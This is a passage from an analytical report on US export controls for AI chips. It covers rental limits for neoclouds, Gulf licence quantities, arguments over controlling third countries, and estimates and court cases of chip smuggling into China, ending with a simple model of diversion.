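Some neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, currently face a limit of zero. Sellers of Nvidia chips have refused to supply them if any of the computing power will go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia's own earlier policy used another kind of ratio limit, under which it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. A neocloud with 20,000 H100s could then have rented 10,000 to Chinese companies, about 13 times the new threshold.

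The sellers have reason to be cautious, since they gain little from a customer who rents 500 chips to Chinese companies and could face an investigation if the number turns out to be 5,000. Their caution means that the 12 million TPP allowance, and the possibility of a licence above it, may be of little use to an operator that needs more hardware.

Stan also reports that thousands of B300s have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month, and Asian data centres are looking for American customers. A fall of that size suggests that sellers can find other users for the displaced chips, though rental prices also tend to fall as chips age. Chinese companies are likely to have more trouble. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)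 describes the challenges they face, and China's government has threatened countermeasures.

### Quantities for the Gulf

Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed US licences since 2023, so the US government can decide how many chips to approve and what to ask for in return. The largest figures date from Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, said it would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and buy several hundred thousand over five years.

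The US government has licensed much smaller quantities, in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The table converts these figures into H100-equivalents, on the assumption that the chips in the UAE agreement are B200s and that each GB300 has the B300's TPP of 60,000.

| Buyer | Quantity | Status | H100-equivalents |
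|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers in the UAE | 500,000 chips a year | Reported preliminary agreement | 1,140,000 a year |
| G42's share of that | 100,000 chips a year | Reported preliminary agreement | 228,000 a year |
| G42 | 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, November 2025 | 133,000 |
| Humain | 18,000 GB300s | Planned first purchase | 68,000 |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300s | Licensed, November 2025 | 133,000 |
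| Microsoft in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | Licensed, September 2025 | 19,000 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | Delivered under earlier licences | 6,800 |

The GB300 rows depend heavily on the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, which is closer to how developers train large models, 35,000 B300s equal about 89,000 H100s.

Delivery figures are much scarcer than announcements, and the large quantities announced for the Gulf are a poor guide to how many chips are there. Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE before the September licences, under 1% of one year's quantity in the preliminary agreement. G42's licence covers about a third of the company's reported yearly share.

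Under the agreement, the UAE agreed to align its national-security rules more closely with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that American officials had approved the first Nvidia licences under the agreement after the UAE made concrete plans for matching investment. The Commerce Department made the G42 and Humain licences conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

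Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's security controls and customer checks through agreements with governments and decisions on individual cases. The quantities are also similar. The rule would have allowed one national validated end user 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, while the G42 licence comes to 2.1 billion TPP, or 1.4 billion at 8 bits.

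A negotiated quantity has clear advantages over a fixed ceiling when the buyer is rich and wants many chips. Officials can approve a first batch, see whether the buyer keeps its promises, and then approve more. The Gulf governments also have more to offer than most, including cheap energy and large investment funds. But such bargains can mix security with other interests, and a promise to finance data centres in Texas does not prevent chip theft in Abu Dhabi. Both governments would also find it awkward to stop at 35,000 chips after announcing a figure of 500,000 a year, even if the first inspections went badly.

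### Who can move the limit?

| Limit | What it restricts | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation (never enforced) | Chips licensed to unapproved buyers in one country | A new rule, or assurances from the country's government |
| January 2026 ratio | Exports of one product to China and Macau | More American sales of that product |
| November 2026 threshold | Unlicensed computing that a data centre provides to Chinese and other D:5 or Macau companies | A new rule; a licence lets one operator exceed it |
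| Gulf quantities | Chips for a named buyer or country | Another licence or agreement |

The 12 million TPP threshold is the hardest current limit to change, because it applies to everyone and BIS has to publish any revision. It is also the only one that tightens as chips improve, since fewer of the newest chips fit within it. But it does not limit how many separate data centres a Chinese company can use. The Gulf quantities are the easiest to raise, since officials can issue another licence without publishing it. Stating them in chips adds to the problem, because an agreement for 100,000 chips a year will cover more computing power each time Nvidia brings out a new model.

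The January ratio and the November threshold also fit together oddly. BIS may approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, where American inspectors have little access, but it requires a licence before a Malaysian data centre can rent out 800 H100s to a Chinese company. One reasonable defence is that the January rule excludes the newest chips, whereas a Chinese company can rent B300s abroad. But a Chinese company that could buy 50,000 H200s for its own data centre would have much less need to rent, so generous licensing under the January rule would undo much of what the November control achieves.

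## The case for leaving third countries uncontrolled

Every design described so far restricts sales to countries that are not US adversaries. Chipmakers, cloud companies and several governments think this is a mistake. They accept controls on China and other embargoed countries, and usually on Chinese companies abroad, but would let everyone else buy freely. Under that policy, the distributor in California could send its 1,000 H100s to Johor without asking BIS, unless it knew the buyer belonged to a Chinese group or meant to supply one. US law treated sales to Malaysia roughly this way until November 2026.

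### Many buyers and few smugglers

*Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the case most fully. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote it in response to a draft of the AI Diffusion Rule. ITIF accepts that smuggling through third countries is a real problem, but argues that a worldwide licence requirement covers everyone, including the vast majority of buyers, who want the chips for lawful purposes, whereas the United States has long aimed export controls at particular users and uses.

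Suppose 1,000 companies order chips, 20 of them are smugglers, and reviewers catch half of the smugglers. If each review takes 38 days, the average for all BIS applications in 2023, the 980 honest buyers wait a combined 37,000 days or so, which is about ten years for each smuggler caught. Licensing looks better if smugglers place unusually large orders, because stopping one could then keep thousands of chips out of China.

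Honest buyers also have to disclose a lot. Fudan University in Shanghai objects that a BIS review would make applicants reveal a data centre's business model, the customers leasing its computing power and the architecture of their AI models, while learning nothing in return. A Chinese university has an obvious interest here, but a Malaysian or Brazilian company could reasonably make the same complaint.

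### Lost sales and Chinese replacements

ITIF's economic argument is that foreign suppliers will meet the demand that Washington stops American chipmakers from meeting. If Singapore could use twice as many chips as the United States allows, a foreign supplier will sell it the rest and have "a foot in the door for future sales". American chipmakers would then have less revenue to spend on designing the next generation. The loss could last, because engineers write software for one supplier's chips and moving it to another's is slow and expensive. Customers who switched from Nvidia to Huawei would therefore be as hard to win back as Nvidia's customers are to win over now.

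Chinese chips are weaker, but ITIF argues that customers can make up the difference by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system does this by linking 384 Ascend chips. It delivers roughly 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but uses about four times as much electricity, which a buyer with cheap power might accept.

The companies made similar arguments. Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" when it came out. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, Huang said the United States should speed up the adoption of its technology abroad instead of limiting it. Microsoft warned in February 2025 that the rule would encourage countries to look elsewhere for AI infrastructure. But it objected mainly to the quantity limits and much less to the security standards for data centres, so it did not necessarily want third countries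 to be free of all controls.

Governments objected to being treated as a risk at all. The two European commissioners who protested in January 2025 said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat. ITIF expected poorer countries to react more strongly. It argued that if Washington forces them to choose between the United States and China, many will choose China, because only the United States is threatening to cut off their chips.

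ITIF would instead control the installation of very large clusters, which it puts at 100,000 to 400,000 chips. Few companies can afford clusters of that size, and some are visible from satellites. This would be much less burdensome than requiring a licence for every sale. But it would still impose a control on third countries, and it would do little to stop smuggling, because a trader who sends 1,000 H100s from Johor to Shenzhen never builds a large cluster in Malaysia.

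### The decision of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It gave much the same reasons as the critics, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The decision also suited a US government that wanted to sell AI hardware abroad. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Humain announced its first purchase of Nvidia chips.

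Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS also issued three guidance documents about chips on the same day, which gave companies more checking to do. One warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, in any country, risked breaking US export law, because the chips had probably been made with American technology without the necessary licence. The administration was therefore making American chips easier for third countries to buy and Chinese ones legally risky to use.

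BIS promised a replacement rule but took 18 months to formally repeal the old one. In the meantime, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, officials began preparing a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand.

The delay caused trouble even for the control on Chinese-owned buyers abroad, which critics of third-country licences generally support. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an enforcement gap may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. Its figure of 18 months for the gap seems too long, since BIS clarified the requirement less than 17 months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule and less than 13 months after shelving it. Whatever the gap's length, the period is a poor test of the policy that ITIF and others want, because that policy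 depends on a clear and enforced rule about who counts as Chinese.

### How far the November 2026 rule went back

The November 2026 rule restored much less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed. A company still does not need a licence simply for being in India, Mexico or Poland, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not bring back country allocations. BIS also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced closed models. In its press statement, BIS says it remains committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", which is close to the critics' aim.

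But the five countries that now face a licence requirement include some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia alone attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Opponents of third-country controls can fairly say that the controls now cover several very important countries, while those left uncontrolled have less at stake.

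The rule also affects chip designers in these countries. A factory must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless evidence shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS has narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's now need a licence for chips designed in the four Southeast Asian countries as well as in China. A start-up in Penang could therefore struggle to get its own design made, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

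### Have buyers switched to Chinese chips?

The argument's most important empirical claim is that controls push buyers towards Huawei, and the public evidence for it is thin. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day or so, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small quantities, in the low thousands, to possible customers in the Gulf and Thailand, but had not completed any deals. Huawei's talks with Serpro in Brazil seem more serious because they follow completed tests.

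None of this shows that US licences caused anyone to switch. Malaysia and Thailand could buy Nvidia chips without a destination-based licence in 2025, and Serpro was probably testing Huawei's equipment before the November 2026 rule. Governments have other reasons to consider Huawei, including price and a wish not to depend on one supplier. Proof would require a buyer that wanted American chips, could not get them in time and bought Chinese ones instead. The November rule is too recent for many such cases to have appeared.

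Supporters of free sales can point to China. In May 2025, Huang called export controls a failure in a question-and-answer session at the Computex trade show, which Tom's Hardware transcribed in *Export control was a failure*. He also said around then that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. This is good evidence that buyers turn to local suppliers when they cannot get the best foreign chips. It is much weaker evidence about Brazil or Malaysia, which have no equivalent of Huawei and whose governments have not pressed companies to buy domestic chips as China's has.

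### How many chips can China export?

Buyers in third countries can switch to another supplier only if it has chips to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Kessler had a policy to defend, but a March 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, also implies low Chinese output. According to the estimate, the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, mostly H200s, and these would provide about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make that year.

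China's own output for 2026 is estimated to be equivalent to about 250,000 H200s. If Chinese companies exported a tenth of that, the rest of the world would get the equivalent of 25,000 H200s, half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Malaysia alone. Even a tenth seems high, because Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, eight times the estimated domestic output. With so much demand at home, Chinese chipmakers have little commercial reason to export, although the government might subsidise a few exports for diplomatic reasons.

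China's output could grow quickly, however. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the Ascend, had doubled the share of its chips that work from 20% to 40% in about a year. SemiAnalysis notes that SMIC gives the Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity, because smaller phone processors are better business, and that this could change fast. Memory is another bottleneck. Ascend chips have depended on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, which the United States restricted in December 2024, but press reports had given Huawei six months' warning and it used the time to build a stockpile.

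US policy also affects how many Huawei chips are left for export. When Washington stops Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they need more Huawei chips at home, which leaves fewer to sell to Malaysians. Selling Nvidia's H200s to China would free more Huawei chips for export. Someone who mainly fears Huawei's expansion into third countries therefore has a reason to be wary of generous sales to China, though Nvidia usually argues for selling more to both.

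### What the new requirements cost

The early costs are mostly in finance. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. Bloomberg reported no cancellations. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) says lenders increasingly want proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. It puts data-centre lending in Southeast Asia at $48 billion. If all four loans are for projects there, they make up about a sixth of that total.

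Waiting for a licence costs a company far less than being refused one. Suppose the company in Johor has borrowed $30 million at 8% interest and spent it on a building. A 38-day wait costs it about $250,000 in interest, less than 1% of what it has spent. A refusal could make the building worthless as an AI data centre. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks are weighing the risk that some borrowers will never get the licences they need. BIS could reduce the cost of a refusal considerably, without approving any more sales, by telling companies early which projects it will refuse.

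Much of the loss also comes from the limit on serving Chinese customers, which is separate from the licence for the five countries. The loans Bloomberg described are for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the region's rented computing market. Someone who wants to control China but leave third countries alone might accept these losses. The losses that count against the five-country licence are those of a Malaysian operator with Malaysian or Japanese customers, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of them.

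The largest figure in circulation is $12.58 billion, which AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes as AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The number comes from SemiAnalysis, and the summary's only source is that firm's article of 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI writes that SemiAnalysis "tracks" this business, which suggests a tally of known deals rather than a forecast, but the summary does not explain how the firm found or valued the deals. The total combines postponed and abandoned contracts, and it could include several years of payments. Without a breakdown, the figure is better treated as the value of business that the rule has disrupted than as an estimate of lost sales.

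Nanos and colleagues also give a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, based on public trade statistics. It appears to measure servers that reached China through Southeast Asia. That would make it more a measure of diversion than of the cost to lawful buyers, so it would make no sense to add it to the $12.58 billion.

### When a shortage of chips protects sales

Defenders of controls dispute the claim about lost sales. They argue that if Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, a chip that doesn't go to Malaysia goes to Texas or Norway, and Nvidia earns the same. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "reshuffles the deck" among countries, which fits this argument.

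The answer depends on how large the shortage is. Let Q be the number of chips Nvidia can make in a year, D the number that buyers worldwide want at the current price, and R the orders that a control removes:

Lost sales = min(Q, D) − min(Q, D − R)

If Nvidia can make 6 million chips and buyers want 7 million, a control that removes 600,000 orders still leaves demand for 6.4 million, so Nvidia loses no sales. If buyers had wanted only 6.2 million, the same control would cut demand to 5.6 million and Nvidia would sell 400,000 fewer chips. The formula assumes a constant price. In practice, with fewer buyers waiting, Nvidia may have to charge less even if it still sells every chip.

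The shortage also varies between products. BIS evidently thought supply was tight in January 2026, because it made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. Yet Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock the month before. The argument is therefore stronger for the newest chips than for older ones, which buyers in poorer countries might otherwise have bought.

The argument that a chip shortage protects Nvidia's revenue is also weaker over longer periods. Chip and memory manufacturers decide how much capacity to build based on the orders they expect, so closing off several growing markets could leave Nvidia with fewer chips to sell in 2029. Even if a shortage keeps Nvidia's revenue unchanged, the operator in Johor and its bank still lose money.

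A licence requirement for third countries costs American chipmakers least when Nvidia has a long queue of customers and Huawei cannot meet demand from its own. Both conditions seemed to hold in 2025 and early 2026. If Nvidia's queue shortens while SMIC's output grows, American companies could lose both the sale and the customer's future business, so BIS would do well to review its list of countries whenever its estimate of Chinese chip production changes.

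## Which design reduces diversion

The arguments for licences, exemptions and caps rest on different assumptions about how smuggling works. If diversion depends mainly on who buys the chips, officials should investigate doubtful buyers and leave the rest alone. If it depends on where the chips go, a licence requirement for a few risky countries should prevent most of it. But if smugglers can get past any screening, a cap is the better choice, because only the number of chips sold limits how many they can take.

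Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the evidence consists of estimates and a few cases that investigators or journalists have described in detail.

### How many chips have reached China?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, though estimates ranged from 1% to 40%.

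Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts these for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%.

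The assumed share of diverted chips that investigators find matters more than any other assumption. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The true total is then 1.3 million if investigators find 10% of diverted chips, 520,000 if they find 25%, and about 160,000 if they find 80%.

The second estimate starts from reporters' interviews with dealers in smuggled chips in China. Following CNAS, Epoch assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each typically sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first estimate. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both estimates rely heavily on press reports and include some of the same chips.

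Epoch reports that a similar calculation by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk gave a lower median of 452,000. Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips in 2025 were newer models, which raises the total computing power without adding many chips. It estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. The share falls to about a quarter if we use the total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

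The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure comes from the firm's own model of where AI chips are made and sent, and has no range.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on the model. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. It would also be enough for 750,000 B200s, which together have the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips, which implies only 1 kilowatt each.

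| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts (about 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents) | None given |

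The Epoch and SemiAnalysis estimates may disagree less than they appear to. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If they kept up that pace, Epoch's median estimate would have reached about 1.1 million by the time SemiAnalysis published.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. They explain that China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China.

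That shows many servers travel through other countries, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence of what was shipped. Nanos and colleagues calculate an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade, which is far too much for an ordinary server.

A reasonable estimate from the evidence is that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and a total above a million by now is plausible. The known cases are limited evidence of how smugglers got the chips, because two companies, Supermicro's customer and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list.

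### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its sales in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

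Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Most of this remains an allegation. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro points out that it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

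*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites press reports that the servers went to OBON, a company in Bangkok. If so, Supermicro needed no licence to ship them there, because BIS did not add Thailand to the destination-based licence requirement until November 2026. Sending them on to China required a licence, which nobody had.

If exports to Thailand had required a licence, officials would have had good grounds to refuse one. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. Supermicro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get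 the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough space.

Liaw could not have lifted a hold imposed by BIS. The false leases might still have fooled a licensing officer, and the defendants allegedly even staged fake servers for Commerce Department inspectors. A licence requirement would therefore have been more likely to stop the later, very large orders than the first ones.

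A cap would have limited Company-1's purchases even if every official had believed the leases. Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the 50,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all of Thailand's unapproved buyers for three years. If that limit had applied to all the orders, licences would have covered at most 50,000, and only if Company-1 had taken the entire allocation. At the same average price, the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the allocation.

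Company-1, based in Bangkok, could not have used the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for allies, but it could have applied to become a national validated end user. It would probably have failed, since applicants had to show how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. The case also casts some doubt on the argument that American companies need less supervision, since the alleged conspirators include a co-founder of an American company.

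### The Megaspeed investigation

Prosecutors have not charged anyone in the Megaspeed case, and the central fact is in dispute. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

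EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

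Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In an earlier New York Times investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an Nvidia spokesman described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud and said that a visit that week had found no evidence of diversion.

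Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed's ties to China cast some doubt on whether it met that condition. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and staff in Singapore told reporters that most of the directors lived in China. A lender with that much collateral may have a great deal of influence over a company without being its parent.

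A licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia would have let officials ask about the loan before the first large shipment and delay later orders on suspicion.

A country allocation would also have limited Megaspeed. The 136,000 chips would have exceeded the combined allocations of Malaysia and Singapore even if all of them had been H100s. But if Nvidia's later count is right, the cap would mostly have blocked lawful rentals, and it would not have helped anyone find missing chips.

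A conditional exemption may have been the best design for the Megaspeed case. If Megaspeed had been a national validated end user under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have had to send BIS regular inventories, which would have given BIS a reason within months to ask about 50,000 missing chips. But Megaspeed probably would not have qualified and would have needed ordinary licences.

### A smaller case with a guilty plea

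Hao Global, a company in Texas, diverted far fewer chips, but the evidence against it is stronger. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea agreement.

None of the designs for third countries would have helped much here. An American company can buy chips from an American supplier without an export licence, because nothing has left the country, and country allocations do not apply to the United States. Catching a buyer who diverts the chips depends on the seller asking questions or on customs officers inspecting outgoing shipments.

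This route may matter more than the attention to Southeast Asia suggests. Nanos and colleagues believe reexports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China, though the details are available only to paying subscribers. If they are right, BIS could require licences for exports to every country in Asia and still miss much of the diversion.

The table compares what each design would probably have done in the three cases, assuming the allegations are true.

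| Design | Supermicro's customer | Megaspeed | Hao Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the destination country | Good chance of stopping the later orders | Could have paused sales from 2024 | Missed the purchase |
| Country allocation | Limited it to about a third | Limited purchases, including lawful ones | Missed it |
| Exemption with inventories and audits | Buyer unlikely to qualify | Would have exposed missing chips, or excluded the buyer | No effect on a domestic purchase |
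| Limit on renting to Chinese companies | Missed it | Covered the large rentals | Missed it |

Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need and still gets them. Some sales inside China fit this pattern. Financing documents suggest that the developer Moonshot AI rents banned servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

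This pattern supports the view that diversion depends mostly on who buys the chips, but the size of an order reveals which buyers are suspect. A limit based on each company's own data-centre capacity would fit the evidence better than a single limit for each country. A buyer with a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,000 H100s, so an order for 30,000 should prompt the seller to ask where the rest will go.

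Approval from the chipmaker is not an adequate substitute. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, and so was Aperia, a Singaporean company whose chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

### A simple model of diversion

A short formula helps to show why the designs perform so differently:

Diverted chips = N × s × e

N is the number of chips that buyers can order, s is the share they intend to divert, and e is the chance that an order meant for diversion goes undetected until the chips have gone. Discovering a scheme later does not bring the chips back, so e counts late discoveries as escapes and is higher than the chance that a scheme is never discovered. Epoch's 25% detection rate includes schemes that investigators uncovered too late, so it implies an e above 75%.

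The numbers below are invented, for a single country where buyers want 200,000 H100s in a year.

| Design | N | s | e | Diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 200,000 | 10% | 90% | 18,000 |
| Cap of 50,000, with every buyer cut equally | 50,000 | 10% | 90% | 4,500 |
| Cap of 50,000, with smugglers ordering first | 50,000 | 40% | 90% | 18,000 |
| Licence for each sale | 200,000 | 5% | 60% | 6,000 |
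| Exemption without monitoring | 200,000 | 10% | 90% | 18,000 |
| Exemption with later audits | 200,000 | 10% | 70% | 14,000 |

The cap reduces N, but its effect on diversion depends on which buyers go without chips. In the example, smugglers want 20,000 chips. If they order early, all 20,000 fit under the cap, and only honest buyers go without. Smugglers have good reason to order early, because smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, according to Epoch.

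A cap limits how many chips a smuggler can divert, but it doesn't stop diversion within the cap. It would constrain a smuggler who wants more chips than the cap allows, as Company-1 allegedly did, but 1,776 chips could still be diverted.

The licence lowers both s and e. Some smugglers won't apply if they have to make a false statement to officials, so s falls from 10% to 5%. Reviewers catch some of the others, so e falls from 90% to 60%. Both reductions depend on the quality of the review. If reviewers approve nearly everything and smugglers know it, s returns to 10% and e to 90%.

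An exemption changes none of the three at the time of sale, but audits can lower e afterwards, mainly because a buyer can be cut off before its next order. However, a government that exempts only very reliable companies may start with a much lower s. If s is 1%, 1,800 chips would be diverted under an unmonitored exemption, fewer than under the licence in the table. The case for exemptions therefore depends on choosing reliable companies, and the government may not discover a bad choice until chips are missing.

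Combining a licence with a cap guards against diversion more reliably than either alone. In the example, smugglers who need a licence seek 10,000 chips and get 6,000, so the cap of 50,000 makes no difference if they order first. The cap becomes useful if the licensing office is overwhelmed or corrupt, or if smugglers learn to write convincing applications.

### Shipments through exempt countries

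The formula treats each country separately, but smugglers can switch to buying through another country. If a new licence requirement stops 12,000 chips from being diverted through Malaysia and smugglers obtain 8,000 through Japan instead, total diversion falls by only 4,000, although Malaysia's figures show a drop of 12,000.

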